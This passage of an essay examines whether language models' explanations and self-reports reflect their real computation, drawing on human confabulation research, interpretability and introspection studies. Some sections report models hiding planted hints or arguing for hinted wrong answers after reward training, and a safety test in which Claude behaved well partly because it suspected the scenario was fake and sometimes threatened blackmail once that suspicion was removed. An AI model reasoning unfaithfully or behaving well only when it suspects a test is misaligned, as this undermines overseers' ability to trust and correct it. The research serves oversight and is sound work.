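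Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. They do not prove that people invent the reasons for their real choices, but a listener could not have told the two kinds of explanation apart by their confidence or detail.

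The most vivid cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Gazzaniga (2002) explains in *The Split Brain Revisited* that the right hemisphere processes the left side of the visual field and controls the left hand, while the left hemisphere does the same for the right. In these patients, only the left hemisphere could talk. *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* describes his best-known test. The experimenter showed a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a chicken's foot to the left, and the patient then pointed to related pictures. He pointed to a shovel with his left hand, to go with the snow, and to a chicken with his right. When the experimenter asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel, the speaking hemisphere, which had not seen the snow, immediately answered that you need a shovel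 to clean out the chicken shed.

Here the experimenter knew the true cause, having shown it only to the hemisphere that could not speak. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly makes up explanations for what the person does. Discover's *The Last of the Split Brain Patients* reports that scientists have studied only a dozen or so patients in this way. Their cases show that a brain can produce a fluent reason without access to the cause, but not how often an intact brain does so.

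### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

If people's reasons are this unreliable, it may seem unfair to demand better ones from a machine. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that many calls for explainable algorithms apply a double standard. They argued that nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and we are content when a judge gives reasons in terms of beliefs and aims, so an algorithm should have to give reasons of that kind and not an account of its inner workings. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes justified, and that algorithms should be more transparent than people in certain situations, such as automated transport.

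The psychological research supports the premise of Zerilli and colleagues but gives us a reason to resist their conclusion. According to Nisbett and Wilson, a plausible reason tends to be correct when the real cause is one that people would expect. We know from experience what motivates other people, so a colleague can often judge whether a doctor's stated reason is the likely one. Networks respond to causes that few people would think of, such as the resolution of a scanner's camera or the intensive care that asthmatic patients used to receive. A plausible reason is therefore weaker evidence about a network than about a person. A lender may also use the same network for every application, so an unnoticed fault will affect all of them.

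It is also easier for a network to meet a higher standard, because we can run it again with one thing changed. If a loan officer refuses an application, we can't return her to the moment before she read it and give her the same form with a different surname. A network's weights stay fixed, and it retains nothing from an earlier run unless someone includes it in the new input, so a tester can submit both forms as if each were the first. If a program picks the words at random, the tester has to run both versions many times and compare how often each decision comes up. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups of people who had seen a cue with groups who had not, whereas an experimenter can test whether a cue changed one particular answer from a network.

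### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this advantage in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to multiple-choice questions, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, or an expert's supposed opinion. The models shifted towards the suggested answers, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the pattern or the expert, much as people who chose the stockings on the far right did not mention their position.

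Later versions of the experiment usually follow four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to C.
3. If the answer changes to C, count it as influenced by the hint.
4. Check whether the explanation acknowledges the hint.

The score is a simple fraction:

faithfulness = (influenced answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

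Suppose a hint changes the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and 12 of the 30 explanations mention the hint. The score is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 questions do not count, because the hint did not visibly change their answers.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning models write out long visible reasoning before they answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another placed the answer in what looked like the question's metadata, and a third was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was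 on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting hints to be brief.

Anthropic then rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their explanations disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote an argument for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, the model is asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument that fish increases the risk.

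Newer models vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, each asked without a hint and with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so an average can hide large differences within one model.

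The scores also depend on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The gap may also arise because answers are shorter, and because in some of the reasoning the model mentions the professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion was decisive. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

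### Reasoning written before the answer

The shopper and the split-brain patient explained decisions they had already made. A model's visible reasoning comes before its answer, so it may help produce the answer as well as explain it. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a model multiplying 17 by 24 can write down 340 and 68, then read them back and add them to get 408. In that case the text is part of the calculation, and a reader can see some of the steps that led to the answer.

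But the model may have settled on its answer without the text. We can test for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then letting the model continue. If it gives the same answer, the missing or corrupted steps did not determine it. Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models and, by Young's account, found that the influence of the written reasoning varied substantially from task to task. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes related work on "reasoning theater", in which researchers examined models' activations and found that some had settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning for show.

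Anthropic acknowledges that its multiple-choice questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. On harder problems, a model may need to write down the steps that matter, so it could not easily leave them out. Visible reasoning would then be most trustworthy on hard problems, where people most need it. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

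### How Claude added 36 and 59

A hint experiment can show that an explanation left out a cause, but not what the network did instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model, to add 36 and 59, and traced which features inside the network influenced which others as it reached the answer, 95.

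The network had used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the total, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits and worked like an entry in a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither result determines the total alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

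When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and human writing contains many explanations of it. Nothing in training had tied those explanations to the paths the network itself used to add. Like the student who said that his mother used Tide, Claude gave the cause most people would expect.

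In this example, the model did a small sum without writing anything down. If it added two long numbers step by step in its visible reasoning, it might actually carry the one. The example also shows a limit of counterfactual tests. Someone who believes Claude's explanation will correctly predict that it answers 94 to 36 + 58. The method Claude describes and the one it uses both give the correct total, so changing the numbers can't help us distinguish them unless the network makes a mistake as a result.

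### Predicting a model from its explanation

For many purposes, explanations would be good enough if they led to correct predictions, even if they misdescribed the computation. Counterfactual simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered inputs, a test that Weld and Bansal's definition of interpretability suggests. Researchers show the observer a question and the model's answer, then ask what the model would answer if the question were slightly different. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it.

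Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanations and A₁ is the accuracy with them. If an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, G = 0.06/0.20 = 30%, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. If G is negative, the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

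Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as heart disease, employees who might quit, and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair came from real datasets and differed in at most two respects, such as a patient's age. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. Each of the 18 models' explanations improved the observers' predictions, with gains of between 11.0% and 36.5% of the possible improvement. The average gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

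One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the vehicle continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to predict wrongly.

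In the questions about income, misleading explanations were more common when the altered detail was education or occupation than when it was sex, race or age. We would expect the opposite if models were concealing their reliance on sensitive characteristics. Mayne and colleagues take the result as a sign that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh the most relevant factors.

A plausible guess can also help an observer, so the gains do not prove that the explanations drew on information about the models' internal workings. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Similarly, outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's research guessed the participants' reasons without having taken part. But the substitute explanations were consistently worse,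 by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have a small advantage in explaining themselves.

People seem to benefit much less than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would answer variations on yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?".

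| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

By the formula above, the explanations produced about 5% of the possible improvement (0.020/0.386). Language models acting as observers gained far more from the same kinds of explanation, on average about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The human study was small and used an old model, but it is still a warning that explanations can make people much more confident in predictions that have hardly improved.

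Their comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not addressed. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled people. One explanation had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth count this among the cases where a convincing explanation did not reveal what would decide the next answer.

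### Reports that follow the wording

Language models also describe their own state, for example as confident or frustrated. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested such reports by changing what sounded plausible but not the situation itself. A faithful report should stay the same.

Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action they rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. After the models used it, their strain ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible and all 200 runs failed. Claude Opus 4.5's rating fell by 1.48 points after it used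 the reset tool, but did not change after it used a control tool that only reported that the system was working.

Szeider then instructed the models to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding, and to treat any talk of strain or resetting as cosmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still reported relief after using the tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it.

The models may have written whatever suited a story about relief. Or the tool's description may have changed something in their activations, which they then reported correctly, as a patient who has taken a sugar pill may really feel less pain. Szeider's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the ratings don't reliably measure how the task is going.

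This does not contradict the finding of Mayne and colleagues, who checked the reasons models gave for decisions against the models' further decisions. A strain rating is not a reason for anything, and Szeider had no later behaviour to compare it with. But one could adapt the method to reasons. Suppose a language model refuses a loan application because of the applicant's district. A tester could add a note that regulators have just fined another lender for penalising districts. The model might still refuse every application it refused before, and approve this one when only the district changes, but now give the applicant's debt as the reason. In that case, its explanations depend on what sounds acceptable.

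### Whether such answers can be explanations at all

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that language models are unable to explain their own answers, not just that they often explain them wrongly. A model produces its explanation in a new run, just as it produced its answer. For Sarkar, a real explanation would draw on the weights, activations or training data behind the first answer. If the model cannot consult these when it writes its explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. He thinks this applies even when the user asks for the answer and the explanation together.

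Sarkar's example of the danger is a group of New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. He proposes that a model asked for its reasons should first state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. These arguments could still help the user. Someone who has asked for a spreadsheet formula usually wants to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and has little interest in how the network produced it.

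This is sensible advice for a user who needs a justification, but it has two weaknesses as an argument that models cannot explain their decisions. First, an explanation can be true even if its author had no access to the cause, just as most drivers are right about why they stopped at a light. Second, a guess that survives a counterfactual test is still useful to the person who asked, though Lewis would call it a lucky guess and count that as a fault.

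Sarkar's argument also depends on the model having no access to what produced its answer. This is not obviously true within a single conversation. To write an explanation, a typical language model processes the earlier text, including its own answer. Its weights have not changed, so the activations for that text are the same as those that led to the answer, and the network can use many of them as it produces each new token. Claude 3.5 Haiku evidently did not use them to describe how it had added 36 and 59. The structure of the network does not rule out such use, but experiments are needed to show whether it ever happens.

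## What a network can report of its own processing

A network can report the cause of a decision only if some physical path leads from that cause to the words of the report. We can list such paths in a computer program, though they are hard to follow in a brain.

An image classifier cannot describe its own processing because it outputs only a score for each category. A developer could attach a second network that writes captions and train it on people's explanations, but it would learn what people say about such pictures. For example, the cancer classifier relied on the resolution of the scanner's camera, but a captioner trained on radiologists' notes would cite the shape of the tumour, because radiologists do. The captioner might do better if it also received the classifier's activations, but someone would still have to train it to describe those instead of the picture.

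A language model uses the same network to make a decision and to explain it. Each token has its own column of activations, which the layers update one after another. At every layer, the network also computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. When a later token reaches that layer, the network compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens and copies in a mixture of their values, weighted toward the best matches. The surrounding program stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. So when a model writes "I refused the loan because", its next words can depend on results stored when it refused the loan, as well as on the text of the application.

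This path has two limits. First, information can move up through the layers or across to later tokens, but never down. If the network computes a result near the top, the lower layers can use it only after the model has written it as a token, because every token starts again at the bottom. Second, the network never receives its weights as input, although they determine how the activations change. If a model has learned to subtract 0.03 for each thousand of debt, it can use that number on every application without being able to look it up.

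Anything a model writes about its own processing or dispositions is a self-report. A self-report counts as introspection if it is accurate because the state it describes caused it. A model has privileged access if it can describe itself better than an outside observer who has the same evidence. Most self-reports have passed neither test. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that one model's description of how it did its own "creative" writing is not a valid example of introspection.

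### The words a model is ready to say

To find out which activations can reach a report, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. It lists how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, calculated one such table for every layer k of a Claude model:

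Jₖ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(k, t)

Here h(k, t) is the activations of token t at layer k, and h(final, t′) is the last-layer activations of the same token or a later one. The average covers many such pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts. In any single prompt, an activation may make a word more likely for reasons specific to that prompt, but the average shows what the activation generally leads the model to say.

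The table then turns any set of activations h into a ranked list of words:

word probabilities = softmax(U · norm(Jₖ h))

U is the table the model uses to convert last-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As an example without the rescaling, a layer might have just two activations, 3 and 1. If the score for "soccer" rises on average by 2 for each unit of the first activation and does not depend on the second, it is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. If the score for "rugby" rises on average by 0.5 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second, it is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5, so "soccer" ranks higher. Each word has a direction in the activations, as a concept did in Kim and colleagues' work on zebras, but nobody has to think of the concept first or collect examples of it.

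When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before Claude answered "Soccer". They then swapped the amounts of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. For example, activations with 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby" would now have 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby". After the swap, Claude said it had thought of rugby.

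The word directions account for little of what the network represents. To measure this, the researchers recorded Claude's activations after requests of the form "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into the part that sixteen word directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part typically held 6–7% of the variance. They then repeated the swaps with each part, adjusted to the same strength, and checked whether the new word became one of the model's five most likely outputs.

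| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new word reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Word directions alone | 88% |
| Word-linked part of the concept | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

Holding the relevant word directions at their original values eliminated even the 5%. The remainder had influenced the report only by changing the word-linked part in later layers.

This result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. A stronger test used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, they first located the intermediate concept without the lens. Swapping the part of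 the concept linked to words changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the word directions fixed.

This is encouraging for explanation, because the concept that produced the answer 8 is already in a form the model can put into words. However, the lens labels concepts with single tokens, so it can miss one that takes a phrase, and a word such as "lack" may stand for something different in the model than it does for a reader. The swaps also fail often. In a test where one swap had to change the answers to several questions, such as a country's capital and its language, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

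### What the words leave out

Much of what a model does never passes through these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

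A second experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. Claude can continue such a passage and break the line at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters the line contains. While Claude was continuing the passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65.

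So a question can bring information into reportable form that the model had been using in another form. Claude's answer of 46 was correct, but it did not come from the representation that determined the line break, because altering one did not change the other. This is a problem for anyone who asks a model for its reasons. A lender's model that has seen thousands of old decisions may refuse people from one district as automatically as Claude continues a Spanish text. If asked about the district, it could work out a sensible reply from the application, but that reply would not depend on whatever caused the refusal. The sum of 36 and 59 may be an example of this, since Claude reported the method taught at school but used another.

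In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers removed the strongest word directions at every token. Claude still wrote fluently, judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions roughly as well as before, but its score on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. We should therefore expect a model's self-reports to be most trustworthy on tasks where it has to combine several steps, and least trustworthy on tasks it has practiced most.

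A network may leave a reason out of its answer even when it could put that reason into words. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never blackmails the executive. Before it had written anything, though, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and related concepts, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its suspicion that the situation was staged had therefore been one cause of its good behaviour, and an explanation that mentioned only the wrongness of blackmail would have been incomplete.

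### A comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues took their idea from global workspace theory, which holds that specialised systems do most of the brain's work without awareness. We become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of these systems, including those for speech. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several rounds of discussion with Anthropic. They call the finding a landmark and see the same division of labour in Claude, where a small set of reportable contents supports flexible reasoning while routine processing goes on outside it.

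Dehaene and Naccache also see a similar limit on self-knowledge in humans and Claude. They write that human introspection is real but mostly restricted to slow, step-by-step computations. For other computations, people make up an interpretation, as Johansson's participants did when they defended choosing a photograph they had rejected. Dehaene and Naccache think Claude's reports probably fail in the same way, and cite its account of how it does addition, but they consider the evidence still insufficient.

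They list several differences from the brain. A stimulus that reaches human awareness sets off a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity, and they asked whether anything enters Claude's workspace in this all-or-none way. Later analyses, partly prompted by their questions, suggest that ambiguous evidence does settle abruptly on one interpretation. The brain also keeps its workspace active through loops, while Claude's network runs once from its first layer to its last for each token. Claude has no body and forms no lasting memory of a conversation. The lens can show about 25 active words at once, while human working memory holds three or four items. Many of those words overlap, however, and the later analyses found only about six coherent ideas.

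Dehaene and Naccache are judging evidence for their own theory, and critics will object that none of it shows whether Claude experiences anything. Whether Claude can explain a decision depends instead on whether the contents it can report include the cause. The experiments with Spanish text and line breaks give examples where they do not.

### Planting a concept

Whereas the hint experiments put a cause in the text, where any reader could see it, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, put one in the model's activations, where only an internal path could reveal it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he chose 50 words at random. For each, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a direction for the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought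 into its processing, added the direction to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer made sense, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could infer the thought from its own output. In one failure, Claude denied that there was an injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason and changed its answer.

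Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way up. Weaker injections usually went unreported, and stronger ones made the model ramble about the concept. In 100 trials with no injection, the publicly released Claude models never claimed to detect one. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore informative, but a "no" barely changes the probability of an injection. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model reports a fifth of them, the chance of an injection after a "no" is still 44% (0.4/0.9).

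Lindsey does not claim that the rest of what the models wrote is accurate. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", and the experiment could not show whether that phrase corresponded to anything in the network.

In another experiment, closer to an ordinary request for reasons, Lindsey started Claude's reply with an out-of-place word, "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. But if Lindsey added the "bread" direction to the activations for the earlier text, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on a stored trace of what it had been about to say, the kind of access that Sarkar's argument rules out. Changing that trace can also produce a false report.

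Gurnee and colleagues found a sign of the same path when they injected no thought but made Claude begin its answer by claiming to have detected one. The most likely next word was "elephant", and the lens showed "elephant" at a comma in the question. When they injected "lightning" into the question, Claude reported lightning at the corresponding point in its answer and not before. Even a made-up answer can therefore have a specific source in the activations.

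### A signal that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stored keys and values alone can carry the information. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the concept before asking whether the model detected anything. The words of the first exchange were the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the model's answers had to come through the stored keys and values.

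With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how stored activations can carry information forward and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Averaging the rates of correct responses with an injection (39.9%) and without one (99.2%) gives an accuracy of about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

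Other prompts worked better than an accurate account of the model's own workings, which suggests the model didn't need one. The best was a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient, plus meaningless filler text, which gave 84%. A prompt with the false claim that the researchers had retrained the model's weights also gave 84% when combined with the document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

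Most of the signal never reached the output. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the layers one by one, "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64 after an injection, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest that training may teach models to deny having internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that, in that study, suppressing the directions involved in refusing requests in Google's Gemma 3 raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model that denies having any information about its processing may therefore be repeating what its training rewarded.

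The signal also contained some information about which concept the researchers had injected. With nine possibilities, a perfect answer would provide log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and the best prompt provided 1.66. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

### Rival explanations for a "yes"

An injection might make a model more inclined to say yes to any question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises this objection to all yes-or-no questions about injections. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that injections in open models also raised the score for "yes" on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

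According to the post, such checks can miss a bias because the effect of a push toward "yes" depends on the starting probability. A push that multiplies the odds of "yes" by seven raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.7% on one question, which nobody would notice, but from 50% to 88% on another. The Qwen experiment allows a fairer comparison because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included ambiguous questions that started at about 50%, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds by about 82, and a general push of that size would move a question from 50% to 99%. The ambiguous questions moved by at most 8 percentage points, so a general inclination to say yes cannot explain most of the effect. Injections do have some effect on unrelated answers, since questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8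 points.

The effect also does not appear in every model. Another LessWrong post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, reports no successes in 400 trials. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found a signal in that model's middle layers, and that the signal faded before the output, as it did in Qwen.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a more fundamental criticism. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone could not reproduce. Second, the model must represent its own state as a state, for example as "my normal processing has changed", and not just react to it. A network could output "my activations were altered" whenever some activation grew too large,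 just as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke without representing anything about itself.

A model can appear to meet the first condition without meeting it. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned to predict labels calculated from their own activations as they read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Although this seemed to require models to examine their own activations, Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier predicted one set of labels at least as well using only the words' initial embeddings, before any layer had processed them. When they made another set of labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

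Concept injection meets the first condition, since the text does not reveal the injection. To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had detected ordinary injections with few false alarms, but they frequently reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention. The models seem to have been detecting something unusual, whatever its source. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because they had no access to those models' activations.

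An explanation doesn't need to meet the second condition. If the applicant's debt caused a refusal, and the report mentions debt for that reason, it hardly matters whether the network also represents its internal state as an internal state. The confusion between tampering and odd input is more serious. Anyone who asks why a model behaved strangely wants to know which cause was responsible, and a report of "injection" in both cases doesn't distinguish them.

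### Preferences that nobody wrote down

An injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and noticing it is not the same as giving a reason for a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found a way to test reports about the reasons themselves. They invented 100 customers, each choosing between two products of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. The products differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each customer a random preference between −100 and 100 for each. The customer took whichever product had the higher total:

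U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

Each x is a feature of the product on a common scale, and each p is how much the customer wants it. Suppose Macbeth's preferences for floor area and ceiling height are 60 and −100. A condo with 0.9 for floor area and 0.8 for ceiling height scores 54 − 80 = −26. One with 0.4 and 0.3 scores 24 − 30 = −6, so other things being equal, he chooses the smaller condo with the lower ceiling.

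The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each customer. The training examples never included the preferences. The researchers then had the models make new choices and inferred from these which preferences the models were actually using. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each feature.

The reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the preferences behind GPT-4o's choices and 0.50 with those behind GPT-4o-mini's, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Common sense could not have produced this, because Macbeth was as likely to hate high ceilings as to love them. When the original models, without the training, answered the same questions, their correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. Nor could the trained models have read the answer from their own choices, since they could not see them. (Further training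 on correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75.)

These controls deal with Nisbett and Wilson's two explanations for people's accurate reports, which are that people guess plausibly or observe their own behaviour. But training might have stored a habit of choosing low ceilings for Macbeth in the weights separately from the fact that he dislikes high ones. The report would then be true without coming from the process that makes the choice.

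### Good choices, poor reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models whose layers they could examine. They kept each model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of new weights, called an adapter, at every layer. The training examples were again only choices, such as which of two washing machines Gregor Samsa would prefer. They compared three lists of preferences for each character: the true ones (p), the ones the model's choices implied (p̂) and the ones it reported (p̃).

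quality of choices = correlation(p̂, p)

accuracy of self-report = correlation(p̂, p̃)

The second measure compares the model's report with its behaviour, so a model that learned the wrong preferences could still score well by reporting them correctly. Two of the copies of Qwen3-32B saved during training differed in a surprising way.

| Saved copy | Quality of choices | Accuracy of self-report |
|---|---|---|
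| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000, the model made good choices for Gregor Samsa and the others, but its reports of what it was weighing were poor. By checkpoint 3000, its choices were only moderately better, but its reports were mostly right, even though nobody had trained it to give them. The choices alone would have given little reason to trust one checkpoint more than the other.

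Smaller Qwen models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate. Reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion weights tended to be the opposite of the truth, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

To find out what had changed between the two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model, Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter layer by layer. The later copy responded to this five or six layers earlier than the first did, which suggests that it stored the preferences lower in the network. They propose that a model can report a preference only if it is stored low enough for the layers that put things into words to use it. This would follow from the fact that information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. A preference that enters near the top can still affect the choice between "A" and "B", but it enters after the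 layers that might have turned it into a number.

An intervention gives this account better support. Qwen3-14B gave poor reports when the researchers trained an adapter on all 40 of its layers. Its reports were markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. The size of the adapter doesn't explain the improvement, because training only later layers produced reports with an accuracy of about zero or below.

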